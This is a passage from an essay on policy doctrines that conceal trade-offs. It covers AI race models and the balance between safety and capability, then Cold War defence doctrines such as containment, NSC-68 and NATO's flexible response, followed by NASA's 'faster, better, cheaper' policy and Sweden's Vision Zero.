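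If α = β = 0.5 and the developer quadruples both budgets, safety keeps the same share of the total and performance doubles. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster halve, so a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding it (odds of 9 to 1) now has about an 82% chance. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 93%. The danger grows whenever θ is greater than α/β, which here is 1. A developer could therefore follow a doctrine of always devoting a fifth of its computers to safety while the danger grew. Nobody knows the value of θ, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does.

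The paper also considers subsidising one competitor's computing power. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the favoured developer wins easily and can use its remaining computing power for safety. But helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely. A doctrine of helping the most careful company win can therefore backfire unless the help is very large.

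Faster AI development harms safety research in a different way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that safety researchers use existing AI systems as tools. If companies replace each generation twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each one. A race also draws people and AI labour away from safety work.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: discounting (how much less a firm values later benefits), the hazard externality (the harm that falls on others), and the contest for the prize. Each part probably needs a different policy instrument. Making firms pay for the harm they cause would address the externality, but a firm could still want to arrive first. An agreement to share the prize would address the contest but would not make an impatient firm more patient. Similar conflicts arise between states,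 as in the model of risky military technologies in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

The results of these models depend on their designers' assumptions, but behavioural evidence gives them some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the players' general appetite for risk alone could not explain their unsafe choices.

### Believing that one policy is best on every count

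People rarely mention these conflicts, which is strange if they are so common. The political scientist Robert Jervis offered one explanation in his 1976 book on misperception in international politics, excerpted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*. Jervis observed that people who value an objective more usually also think it will be easier to achieve and require less sacrifice than people who value it less do.

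His examples come from foreign policy. A government that opposed higher defence spending argued both that its critics had exaggerated the threat and that its plans would be adequate if the threat turned out to be real. Realists and idealists in America disagreed about how much military power to use. Each side thought its policy served both the national interest and morality, and neither would admit to giving anything up.

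Sometimes one policy is better in every way. But suppose someone's case for racing depends on four separate beliefs: that advanced AI will be easy to control, that the rival is racing, that the winner will gain a lasting advantage, and that many people would die because of a delay. If each belief independently had an even chance of being true, all four would be true only one time in sixteen. Someone who holds all four with confidence may have excellent evidence, or may have preferred racing first and come to the beliefs afterwards.

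Jervis thought the habit made people slow to learn. A leader who believes a policy is best in every respect will dismiss evidence that it is failing in one, because it still seems best in the others. A leader who accepted a known drawback at the start will notice sooner when it becomes too serious. For example, a company that admits its pause will probably use up two months of its lead can check the actual loss against that estimate. If it instead expects caution to win customers, it has no such estimate and can always decide to wait longer for them.

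### Trade-offs that people punish

Leaders may also see a conflict perfectly well and have good reasons not to discuss it. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react to a "taboo trade-off", which sets something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. (The first of these researchers is the Philip Tetlock who studied forecasting.)

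In the first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged five routine purchases, such as food and a house, and nine that American law forbade or restricted, including votes, body parts and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the routine purchases averaged 2.68 and the other nine averaged 4.48. Libertarians were hardly bothered by these nine, but liberals, conservatives and socialists were.

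The second experiment, in which 228 people read a story about a hospital manager named Robert, reveals more about leaders. In the taboo version, Robert could pay a million dollars to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver, or spend the money on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the "tragic" version, which set one sacred thing against another, he had one liver for two dying boys. The versions also differed in whether Robert found the decision easy or agonised over it, and in what he chose.

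People were angriest when Robert kept the money, but they also objected to his thinking about it. In the taboo version, average outrage was 4.48 when he deliberated for long and 3.23 when he decided quickly. Even when he saved Johnny, long deliberation raised outrage from about 1.5 to 3.4. In the tragic version the effect reversed, with outrage at 3.18 after long deliberation and 4.37 after a quick decision.

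These studies used questionnaires about imaginary cases, and results about a hospital manager may not apply to the head of an AI company. Still, they suggest why a leader might prefer a doctrine that hides the conflict between safety and revenue. A leader who openly says "we weighed the risk of a catastrophe against next year's sales" invites anger, even after choosing safety. Goldgeier and Tetlock (2001) note in *Psychology and International Relations Theory* that decision makers try hard to show that they never made such a comparison, while their opponents try equally hard to show that they did.

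The easiest way to avoid a conflict between aims is to describe the choice differently. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once it is presented as routine or tragic. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) similarly argues that in war, taboos against particular weapons may restrain individuals less when they conflict with other norms. An AI company that releases a risky model to protect its revenue is trading safety for money, which is a taboo trade-off. If the company says instead that a pause would let a more reckless rival shape the future, it presents the choice as a tragic one between two catastrophes, and the public may well admire it for agonising.

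The second description may be true, and Anthropic's argument about careless competitors has this form. One way to check is to look at decisions where safety would cost a company money but not affect its position in the race. If the company still refuses to spend the money, careless competitors are probably not the reason it compromises on safety elsewhere.

### Safety work that pays for itself

The main objection is that safety and capability often rise together. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Jensen and colleagues allow for this in their equations, where θ can be zero or negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that kept crashing, so a manufacturer has to make it safe to make it competitive. They add, however, that this does not hold for choices about how to use a finished product. Letting the same car drive itself on city streets as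 well as motorways makes it more useful but also more dangerous.

There is good evidence that the two can increase together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers used people's ratings of answers to train a language model. Human judges preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger that had not been trained this way. The training also made the model slightly worse at some standard language tests, even after the researchers greatly reduced the losses by mixing in some of the original training data.

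In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of many language models a single score for general capability and checked how closely these scores tracked results on safety tests. More capable models did better on many of the tests, including one of truthfulness. They did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge. How often safety and capability rise together therefore depends heavily on what one counts as safety. A correlation between scores also can't show that safety research raises capability. Ren and colleagues worried instead that companies would present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

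Even if most safety work were profitable, the conflict would remain for the rest. A company that notices the profitable part has commercial reasons to do it whatever its doctrine. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that add the most safety within that limit. Redwood Research adds that developers do not always choose in this way. Suppose the limit is 10 points of usefulness and three safety measures would reduce usefulness by 4, 6 and 8 points. The developer can adopt the first two. If it then finds a fourth measure that makes the model safer and adds 2 points of usefulness, it can adopt that one and give up 12 points for the others, which would let it replace the 6-point measure with the 8-point one. All three would require 18 points,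 so it still has to decide which one to leave out.

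## Defence doctrines: containment, flexible response and their successors

AI doctrines are too recent for outsiders to know what their writers left out, or why. For older defence doctrines, historians have read the drafts and minutes, and some of the writers later admitted what they had omitted. The four cases here come from American and NATO policy, and range from a diplomat's cable in 1946 to a general's order in 2008 to stop using a fashionable concept.

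### Containment and its strong points

The diplomat George Kennan supplied much of the thinking behind the American policy of containment. In February 1946, as deputy head of the American mission in Moscow, he sent Washington the Long Telegram. He attributed Soviet hostility to an old Russian sense of insecurity that Marxist ideology merely dressed up. He thought nothing the West offered would change Stalin's mind, but that Stalin had no timetable and would retreat when he met resistance. The cable contained only a rudimentary plan for dealing with this and, as The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* points out, did not include the word "containment".

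Kennan (1947) introduced the word "containment" in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, an article published that July under the name "X". He called for patient and vigilant containment, using "counter-force" wherever Soviet policy pushed. He expected Soviet power to break up or mellow if the pressure lasted.

Kennan's term "counter-force" could mean a loan to Italy or an army division in Turkey. Wright's *Mr. "X" and Containment*, which draws on Kennan's papers from 1944 to 1947, finds that the idea had military implications from the beginning, although Kennan is usually remembered as having meant measures like the loan. Kennan expected containment to succeed mainly through political firmness, but his confidence in that firmness rested on American military superiority.

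Within about two years of the article, the Truman administration had launched the Marshall Plan to rebuild Western Europe's economies and joined the North Atlantic Treaty. It is doubtful how much credit the doctrine deserves for these policies. Truman had announced aid to Greece and Turkey four months before the article appeared. *Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg, 1999) dates the policy to the Potsdam conference of July 1945, when Secretary of State James Byrnes in effect accepted Soviet control of the areas Soviet armies held and drew a line around the rest.

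Containment did give its followers a shared goal and, unlike many slogans, ruled out specific options. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the historian John Lewis Gaddis argues that Democrats and Republicans alike wanted Soviet leaders to change their outlook, without appeasing them or going to war.

Containment left a lot open to interpretation. The columnist Walter Lippmann saw the problem within about two months of the doctrine appearing in print in July 1947. In a series of articles that autumn, he predicted that it would tie the United States to military holding actions all round the Soviet periphery, with Moscow choosing where the next one happened.

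Kennan himself counted five centres of industrial and military power that mattered: the United States, Britain, the Rhineland, Japan and the Soviet Union. He thought it was enough to keep the Soviet Union from gaining any of the others, so he didn't want to hold the whole periphery. China was not on the list, so Washington could accept a Communist victory there without sending an army.

In *Strategies of Containment* (1982), Gaddis distinguished two forms of containment, strongpoint defence and perimeter defence. In a strongpoint defence, a government starts from limited means, decides which interests are vital, and responds at places and with tools of its own choosing. A perimeter defence treats no area as peripheral, so the government has to be able to respond wherever the other side moves.

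### A strategy paper without a price

In January 1950 Paul Nitze took over Kennan's job as head of the State Department's planning staff. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August, and the Communists had won in China. By April his team had finished NSC-68, a top-secret strategy paper. NSC-68 still called the policy containment and reaffirmed the aims of a 1948 paper from Kennan's time, but it also stated that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". An official who believed this could not dismiss the loss of China or Korea as unimportant.

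Nitze knew that this would be expensive. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, had promised Truman a military budget of about $13 billion, and the officers working with Nitze could at first imagine only small additions. Nitze himself estimated about $40 billion a year for four or five years. In a 1993 lecture, reprinted with the documents in *NSC-68* (Drew, 1994), he recalled that Secretary of State Dean Acheson had told him to leave the figures out so that the government could decide on the right policy before planning how to carry it out.

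Nitze had given a blunter reason forty years earlier. *NSC-68*, a chapter from a Cornell University Press biography of him, reports that he told a seminar in 1953 that the whole security effort would have cost about $50 billion a year, and that other officials would never have agreed to the policy paper with such a figure in it. This is an example of displacement by people who knew what cost they were leaving out.

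Acheson's reason had some merit, since a government that starts from a $13 billion ceiling will tend to find a threat that costs $13 billion to meet. Truman, who had talked of cutting military spending to between $5 billion and $7 billion, noticed that the costs were missing. Within a week of receiving the paper, he sent it back and asked what the programmes would cost.

North Korea invaded the South in June, before Truman had received an answer. Acheson had publicly left Korea outside the American defensive perimeter in January, and it wasn't on Kennan's list either, but Truman sent troops. He approved the paper's conclusions in September, and by the end of the year he had endorsed a defence budget of $48.2 billion.

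Money takes time to spend, so the outlays in the official series from the U.S. Census Bureau (2003), in *National Defense and Veterans*, climbed over three years:

| Fiscal year | Defence outlays | Share of GDP | Army personnel | Air Force personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $13.7 billion | 5.0% | 593,000 | 411,000 |
| 1953 | $52.8 billion | 14.2% | 1,534,000 | 978,000 |
| 1955 | $42.7 billion | 10.8% | 1,109,000 | 960,000 |
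| 1960 | $48.1 billion | 9.3% | 873,000 | 815,000 |
| 1968 | $81.9 billion | 9.4% | 1,570,000 | 905,000 |

The Korean War explains much of the peak. But the fighting stopped in July 1953, and in 1955 the country was still spending more than three times as much as in 1950, so the war can't account for the whole increase.

Nitze thought even the peak was too little. As the Truman administration was leaving office, he complained that its security programmes had never been consistent with its stated objectives. Defence officials had told him that nobody had designed the programmes to meet those objectives. This is perhaps to be expected, since a commitment that applies "everywhere" doesn't imply any particular budget.

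NSC 68 also left open what winning a war would mean. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for clear objectives in case of a global war. Nitze's staff drafted three possible answers: American dominance, world government, or a balance of power. Acheson stopped the work because he thought word of it would leak and do enormous damage.

In *Introduction*, Ahlberg (2024) reports that Kennan, at a State Department event in 1987, regretted that policymakers had never understood that containment was supposed to prepare for a settlement with Moscow. Nitze's team had written that talks must always remain possible, but they decided to wait until the military build-up was well under way. There was a case for waiting, but a doctrine that postpones one of its goals until its holders are strong enough should specify how strong that is, or they may never pursue that goal.

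The conflict between limited means and unlimited commitments was most painful in Vietnam, where more than 50,000 American troops died. In his Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis writes that Lyndon Johnson assumed American means could expand as needed. Because Washington would neither escalate sharply nor withdraw, Hanoi controlled the extent of the fighting at every stage, much as Lippmann had feared.

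Kennan wrote in December 1965 that he did not know what victory in Vietnam would mean. Other believers in containment supported the war. Richard Haass, who later ran the State Department planning staff that Kennan had once led, says in *Interview with Richard Haass* (Kimmage and Rojansky) that a person could accept containment and take either side. The doctrine did not show which goal should give way in the largest decision made in its name.

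### Massive retaliation and small wars

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, wanted to spend less on defence. His "New Look" policy relied on nuclear weapons for tasks that would otherwise have needed soldiers. In January 1954 his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would deter aggression with "massive retaliatory power" and would respond at places and by means of its own choosing. Critics shortened this to "massive retaliation".

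The New Look worked well as a guide to budgets because officials could tell from it which service had to shrink. Between 1953 and 1955 the Army lost 28% of its people, while the Air Force, which would deliver most of the bombs, lost 2%. Gaddis counts the New Look as a return to choosing where to resist. But Eisenhower spent far more than Truman had in 1950, so the distinction between defending strong points and defending a perimeter explains only part of the difference in cost.

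The saving came at the expense of credibility in small conflicts. Let p be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the defender will carry out a threat, d the damage if it does, and g what the attacker hopes to gain. The threat deters when

p × d > g

If an attacker values the prize at 10 and the harm from nuclear retaliation at 1,000, a chance of retaliation just over 1% is enough to deter the attack. This is the argument for massive retaliation, and it is fairly good. But the chance of retaliation depends on how much harm the defender would suffer as a result. Once Soviet bombs could reach American cities, a president who used nuclear weapons to defend a border district would risk the destruction of New York, and an attacker might well put the chance of retaliation below 1%. If the threat then failed to deter an attack, the president had to choose between nuclear war and doing nothing.

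Less than four months after Dulles spoke, the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam fell to Communist forces, and Eisenhower did not intervene. But during the 1954–55 crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons as one would use a bullet, and China eased off within weeks. Historians still disagree about whether the threat had much effect.

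The best-known critic was Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959. In *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960) he argued for a "flexible response", meaning forces able to fight at any level. Taylor had a stake in the argument, since his own service had lost the most from the New Look. John F. Kennedy adopted the idea, and with it the ambition to respond wherever aggression occurred.

### When NATO would use nuclear weapons

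NATO took longer to change. Its 1957 strategy, MC 14/2, still relied on early use of nuclear weapons and ruled out any concept of limited war with the Soviet Union. In 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, urged the allies to build up conventional forces so that they would not have to use nuclear weapons at once. Many Europeans disliked this because a long war would wreck their countries even if it stayed conventional, and preparing for one might suggest to Moscow that America would not risk its own cities to defend Hamburg.

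The alliance adopted flexible response in December 1967, after France had left its integrated military command, and issued it as MC 14/3 the following month. The document set out three kinds of response to an attack:

- **Direct defence** meant stopping the attacker at whatever level of fighting the attacker had chosen.
- **Deliberate escalation** meant raising the scope or intensity of the fighting, possibly by using some nuclear weapons, to persuade the attacker to give up.
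- **General nuclear response** meant a full-scale nuclear strike.

NATO's doctrine of flexible response did not state when the alliance would move from one level of response to the next. American officials could read it as a promise to delay escalation as long as possible, while European officials could read it as a promise to escalate soon enough to deter Moscow from attacking. West Germans had a particular problem, because using nuclear weapons early meant using them near the border, and using them later meant using them deeper inside West Germany.

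This wording let fourteen governments plan and train together and share the costs of a common defence. They had agreed on an abstract principle, which Sunstein contrasted with incompletely theorised agreements on what to do. Their disagreement kept returning when they made decisions about equipment, because those decisions had to be specific.

How much ammunition an army needs depends on whether it expects to fight for weeks or to escalate early. NATO's target was thirty days' supply, but many allies fell well short. In 1984 Senator Sam Nunn proposed withdrawing up to 90,000 American troops from Europe unless the allies did more, but the Senate rejected the proposal. A separate dispute over new American missiles in Europe drew enormous crowds of protesters in West European cities in the early 1980s.

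The allies did not know about a more serious gap between doctrine and intention. In 1983 McNamara, the main American advocate of flexible response, disclosed that he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had agreed. If he remembered correctly, neither president meant to keep the American promise to use them first if necessary to defend Western Europe. McNamara, Kennan and two other former officials had publicly called for a policy of no first use in 1982, and four West Germans had defended the promise, replying that such a policy would make conventional war more likely.

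Jane Stromseth's history, *The Origins of Flexible Response* (1988), presents the strategy as a political compromise whose ambiguity let the allies agree. There were good reasons for this compromise. France's departure had shown that the alliance could lose members over strategy, and forcing West Germany to accept either an early or a late nuclear threshold might have done more harm than any ammunition shortage. The ambiguity was also useful against the Soviet Union, because its planners could not rely on a safe period of conventional fighting.

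The allies could in principle have kept Moscow uncertain by agreeing on a threshold and keeping it secret. They stayed vague with one another because they could not agree, and the deterrent benefit was partly a by-product. No war ever tested the arrangement. If one had, the governments would have had only hours to settle a question they had failed to settle in twenty years.

The ambiguity was probably worth it on balance, for two reasons that don't apply to every doctrine. Everyone knew the American president would make the final decision, because he controlled most of the weapons. The doctrine was also meant to prevent the situation in which the disagreement would matter. This second reason could also apply to a deterrence doctrine such as MAIM, the proposal to threaten sabotage against bids for AI dominance. It can't apply to a doctrine about releasing AI models, because developers have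 to use that doctrine every time they finish a model.

### The search for one word

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, containment no longer had a target. Goldgeier's *A Complex Man with a Simple Idea* describes how officials in Bill Clinton's administration looked for a replacement in 1993. Staff at the National Security Council called the search the "Kennan Sweepstakes", because whoever found the right word might become as famous as Kennan. Anthony Lake, the National Security Adviser, wanted an idea simple enough for a bumper sticker. His aide Jeremy Rosner came up with "democratic enlargement".

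Lake presented the doctrine of enlargement in a speech in September 1993. He said the United States had spent the Cold War protecting Western Europe and would now enlarge the community of democracies to take in the former communist countries. Enlargement became the theme of the 1994 National Security Strategy.

The word coordinated very little, and it attracted so little notice that in 1994 State Department officials invited Kennan to a private dinner and asked him to help find a better rationale. Kennan, then 90, had spent decades explaining what he meant by "containment". He told them that it was a mistake to squeeze the world's complexities into one word, and that they should try to write "a thoughtful paragraph or more".

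The policy behind the word was more effective. NATO offered the prospect of membership, and governments in Central and Eastern Europe made political and economic reforms to qualify. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, and seven more countries, including the Baltic states, followed in 2004.

"Enlargement" meant expanding both the group of democracies and the NATO military alliance. Russia could in theory join the first, and Clinton's officials believed they could expand the alliance and still keep good relations with Moscow. Kennan thought these goals conflicted. In 1997 he called expanding NATO "the most fateful error" of American policy since the Cold War, and predicted that it would inflame nationalist and anti-Western opinion in Russia. Records of Clinton's talks with Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, show that the Russians bitterly resented the expansion despite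 Clinton's efforts to make it easier to accept.

Kennan was largely right about the reaction, but that doesn't settle whether the policy was a mistake. Goldgeier thinks enlargement did the region much more good than harm. He argues that without it, the Baltic states could easily have ended up like Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova, with Russian troops on their territory. He also asks why Moscow should have had a say in its neighbours' alliances. The political scientist Kimberly Marten, whom he cites, doubts that holding back would have improved relations with Russia, because its real grievance was the loss of superpower status. Kennan also had major concerns about NATO when it was being created in the late 1940s, so his 1997 warning reflected long-held doubts rather than a fresh reading of the evidence.

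At least one option made the conflict easier to see. In 1993 the Pentagon developed the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to every former Soviet and Warsaw Pact country, including Russia. It offered weaker protection but offended Moscow less. Haass recalls that when he joined George W. Bush's administration in 2001, he suggested strengthening the Partnership or offering Russia some limited form of membership. By then enlargement had too much momentum for anyone to take up either idea.

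The policy also had a weakness unrelated to Russia. The prospect of membership gave governments a reason to reform, but only until they joined. Goldgeier points to the later rise of authoritarianism in Poland and Hungary. AI policy could easily repeat this if it rewards a developer for meeting a standard once and never checks whether the developer still meets it.

### Effects-based operations

Effects-based operations began with a sensible point about bombing. Planners of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, including David Deptula of the US Air Force, reasoned that they could put an air-defence centre out of action by doing just enough damage to stop the crew working. This freed aircraft for other targets. On this reasoning, a planner should start from the desired effect, in this case a silent radar network, and work back to the bombs needed to achieve it.

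Over the next decade this grew into a general theory of war. Joint Forces Command, which ran joint training and developed new concepts, added methods for mapping an enemy's political, military, economic and social systems as a network, so that staff could work out where to apply pressure. The theory appealed because soldiers, airmen and diplomats could all plan in terms of effects. The concept spread into exercises, teaching and the practice of allied armies.

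The doctrine concealed a conflict between central planning and the initiative of commanders in the field. Planners can reliably predict that a bombed power station will stop producing electricity, but not whether a frightened government will surrender, resist or do something nobody thought of. If a plan depends on a chain of five independent effects, and the planners are right about each one 80% of the time, the whole chain works only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. Staff can respond by gathering more information and adjusting the plan more often, but then subordinates spend their time reporting upwards and waiting. Knox, by contrast, had wanted doctrine in 1915 so that captains could act without asking.

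The concept's problems showed early. In 2002 the command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise costing about $250 million, in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the enemy. He sent messages by motorcycle to avoid interception, attacked without warning, and sank sixteen American ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do. They had other things to test and couldn't end the exercise on the second day, but the concept survived despite having done badly. In 2006 Israel, whose commanders had absorbed similar ideas, fought a disappointing war in Lebanon.

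In August 2008 General James Mattis, who by then led Joint Forces Command, ordered it to "no longer use, sponsor, or export" the concept. In his published guidance he wrote that it assumed a degree of predictability nobody could achieve, encouraged headquarters to micromanage, and used language people found hard to understand. He made an exception for targeting "closed systems" such as power grids, where planners can measure effects and where the idea had roughly originated.

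Some airmen wrote that the approach had proved itself in combat and that Mattis was blaming it for other people's bad applications. They had a point, since his own command had largely created the elaborate version he attacked. His order also bound only that command, and the Air Force kept using its own version. Still, heads of organisations rarely withdraw a signature idea in writing, with reasons and a statement of what to keep. Nobody had the authority to do that for containment, and Kennan objected for half a century to what others did with it without being able to stop them.

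### Choosing famous doctrines after the event

All four cases contain a hidden conflict that later caused trouble, partly because writers tend to pick doctrines that people remember, and people remember the ones that led to wars, protests or angry memoranda. Suppose there had been forty defence doctrines since 1945 and only ten had hidden a serious conflict. Anyone who picked four from those ten would find a hidden conflict every time, but wouldn't learn how common such conflicts were among the forty.

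Hindsight also changes how a doctrine looks. When Gaddis wrote *Strategies of Containment*, around 1980, Vietnam was recent and Soviet victory still seemed possible, so he described American strategy as alternating between two kinds of containment. After the Soviet collapse, he saw much more continuity and more strength in it, though the documents from the 1940s had not changed. If the Soviet Union had lasted another thirty years, people might now cite containment as an example of drift.

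A doctrine's effects are also hard to separate from those of the events around it. Fordham (1997) notes in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* that accounts of the build-up after 1950 nearly always centre on NSC-68. But Truman didn't approve it until after North Korea had invaded, so we can't know what would have happened without the invasion. Trachtenberg goes further. He reads NSC-68 as a call to roll back Soviet power, which no administration carried out, and he thinks the country did well to ignore it. In his view, such texts misdirect attention by design, because their writers need a grand theory to justify a simple strategy. The grand theory of the Cold War was a clash of world systems, while the practical danger was a dispute over how strong West Germany should become.

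These cases are better evidence of how doctrines conceal trade-offs than of how often they do. Nitze and Acheson understood what their strategy would cost and left the figure out for that reason. Nobody in NATO was confused about the nuclear threshold. So when a doctrine omits a conflict, that is weak evidence that its drafters haven't noticed it. NATO also lived with a hidden conflict for more than twenty years, which counts against treating every ambiguity as a fault.

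To find out how often doctrines fail in this way, a researcher would have to choose them before knowing how they turned out. The researcher could take the main theme of every American National Security Strategy since the 1980s, have readers judge from the text alone whether it ranks its goals, and then check what happened when those goals clashed. The sample would include "democratic enlargement", along with several themes that almost nobody remembers.

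## Civil doctrines: faster spacecraft, zero road deaths and inflation targets

Civil doctrines are easier to evaluate than defence doctrines because lost spacecraft, road deaths and price rises are measured. NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" produced a series of low-cost successes, then four failures in a year. Sweden's Vision Zero has shaped road design since 1997 but has not eliminated road deaths. Inflation targeting worked smoothly as long as keeping prices and output steady required the same interest rates.

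### Three goals in one phrase

Dan Goldin became head of NASA in 1992, when the agency was building a few very expensive spacecraft. Goldin (2020), in *A Very Public Failure*, explains that engineers almost have to guarantee success when each launch costs so much. He wanted many small spacecraft, built quickly, so that NASA could afford to lose one.

In his 2001 book on NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" policy, Howard McCurdy counted 16 missions between 1992 and 1999. Ward (2010) uses McCurdy's figures to defend the policy in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*. Nine of the first ten missions succeeded, including Mars Pathfinder, which landed a rover in 1997 for about a fifteenth of what the Viking mission had cost two decades earlier. Four of the five missions in 1999 then failed, and six of the 16 failed overall.

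Two of the 1999 losses came from one project, Mars '98. In September, Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low into the Martian atmosphere because its builder, Lockheed Martin, had supplied navigation data in English units to a team that expected metric ones. Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December. Its legs probably sent a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software shut down the engines in mid-air. A ground test could have caught this, but engineers had wired the sensors wrongly and didn't repeat the test with the wiring corrected.

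Investigators wanted to know why nobody had caught these small mistakes. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) compares the budget with that of Pathfinder, which had cost about $200 million to develop. Mars '98 cost about $190 million for an orbiter, a lander and roughly three times as much science, and the report judges it underfunded by at least 30%. The launch date, rocket, science and cost were all largely fixed, so only risk could vary. Lockheed Martin's engineers worked 80 hours a week or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, and still tested the software too little.

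In a report on the orbiter published the same month, a second board also found deep cuts in money and staff, and too much emphasis on "faster" and "cheaper" (NASA, 2000). NASA's *Enhancing Mission Success* (2000) records that the number of NASA projects tripled under the doctrine while the agency cut its civil service workforce by 24%. The Space Review quotes Rob Manning, Pathfinder's chief engineer, as later saying that each new mission attempted more per dollar with less experienced people.

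So the projects held their cost, schedule and science goals fixed and sacrificed reliability, which "faster, better, cheaper" doesn't mention. Ward reports that the doctrine's leaders would call a mission with half the capability "better" if it cost a tenth as much. This weakens the possible defence that "better" covers reliability, because the word then mostly repeats "cheaper" and no longer protects anything the other two words put at risk. The orbiter board's replacement slogan, "Mission Success First", at least ranked the goals.

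### How many failures were acceptable?

Ward's defence is that NASA should count successes per dollar, not per attempt. The 16 missions, ten of which succeeded, together cost less than Cassini, a single traditional large mission to Saturn.

Mosher, Bitten and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating Small Satellites*, had already tested this idea by comparing 18 missions run under the doctrine with ten traditional ones. Of the newer missions, 28% failed completely, compared with 10% of the traditional ones. To measure scientific output, the researchers multiplied the number of instruments on each spacecraft by the number of months they worked, counting a lost mission as zero. The newer missions produced 0.82 instrument-months per million dollars and the traditional ones 0.52.

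That comparison predates the loss of the Mars orbiter and lander. Science News' *Reviewers see red over recent Mars programs* puts the cost of the orbiter at $125 million and the lander at $165 million. Adding that $290 million of spending and no science lowers the 0.82 to about 0.70, which is still well ahead.

The measure is crude because it treats every instrument as equally valuable. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Mission Size Trade-offs for NASA's Earth and Space Science Missions* (2000) warns that simple formulas can't capture scientific return, and that physics prevents small satellites from answering some questions. But *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* (Dillon and Madsen, 2015) compared all uncrewed NASA missions launched from 1974 to 2007 on scientific publications per dollar, and the doctrine's missions also did better on that measure. The doctrine was probably a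 good way to buy science.

This argument justifies accepting some losses across a fleet, but not ignoring a visible fault in one spacecraft. Mosher and colleagues calculated that NASA should pay to eliminate every failure only if doing so added less than 18% to the cost of all the missions. They assumed that nobody can tell beforehand which spacecraft will fail. On Mars Climate Orbiter, however, the navigators saw anomalies during the flight that came from the mix-up of units, and nobody tracked down the cause. Spear makes a similar distinction in *NASA FBC Task Final Report* when discussing Goldin's remark "It's OK to fail". Goldin meant it to encourage managers to take on difficult missions, but Spear, who had managed Pathfinder, thought failures from plain mistakes intolerable.

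NASA does not appear to have had a policy in the 1990s on what failure rate was acceptable. Goldin said in 2020 that the approach needs "one to two failures out of ten". The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Faster, Better, Cheaper* (2001) found that the agency had never defined the doctrine, so it could not measure progress towards it. The Mars assessment team found that managers had different ideas of what counted as a prudent risk. Spear listed a success rate above eight in ten as a possible measure, but in a report he finished after both Mars spacecraft were lost.

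A stated acceptable failure rate would have let officials conclude by the end of 1999 that they had probably exceeded Goldin's limit. If each mission had an independent 10% chance of failing, six or more failures in 16 would happen about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 8% of the time if the chance were 20%. More usefully, a project manager required to show an 80% chance of success could have refused the Mars '98 budget years earlier.

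Without an agreed figure, people could pick whichever one suited them. Ed Weiler, NASA's head of space science, told reporters that about 97% of the $18 billion of hardware launched since 1992 had succeeded, according to Spaceflight Now. Counting by mission instead, NASA estimated that about two in three of the projects that pushed the doctrine's limits had succeeded. Both figures are accurate, but the first includes a lot of expensive spacecraft built the old way.

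CBS News quoted Weiler as saying of the two losses, "We found the boundary." NASA found it by crossing it, which was tolerable because it cost a few hundred million dollars and nobody died. An AI developer can look for the limits of a customer-service product in this way, but not for those of a system whose failure might be catastrophic. Ward's arithmetic doesn't apply to such a system.

### A goal of zero

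Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997. The policy starts from the ethical view that nobody should be killed or suffer lifelong injury in road traffic, according to *This is Vision Zero*, published by the Swedish transport agency, Trafikverket. Designers are to assume that people will make mistakes, and to keep crash forces within what a human body can survive.

An engineer can apply the zero-deaths doctrine. The survivable speed is around 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians and around 70 km/h where cars can collide head-on. To allow faster traffic on a country road, officials should put a barrier between the lanes. The doctrine keeps speeds survivable until somebody pays for a safer road, whereas NASA's managers had no rule as clear as that.

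The doctrine is much less clear about money. Elvik's *Can injury prevention efforts go too far* treats the goal as a case of a general principle, minimising mortality. Taken to its conclusion, that principle leads to a "survival lottery", in which the state would kill healthy people chosen at random and use their organs to save a larger number of patients. Almost nobody would accept that, so minimising deaths can't be our only ethical principle. Elvik's more practical objection is that preventing the last road deaths would be so expensive that more people might die of other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million kronor would save two lives if spent on barriers and five if spent on ambulances. A government that chose barriers because its goal was zero road deaths would save three fewer people.

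Defenders can reply that Vision Zero places a duty on the people who design and run roads, not a general duty on everyone to minimise deaths. This answers the lottery objection but only partly answers the one about money, because although a road agency can't buy ambulances, the government that sets its budget can.

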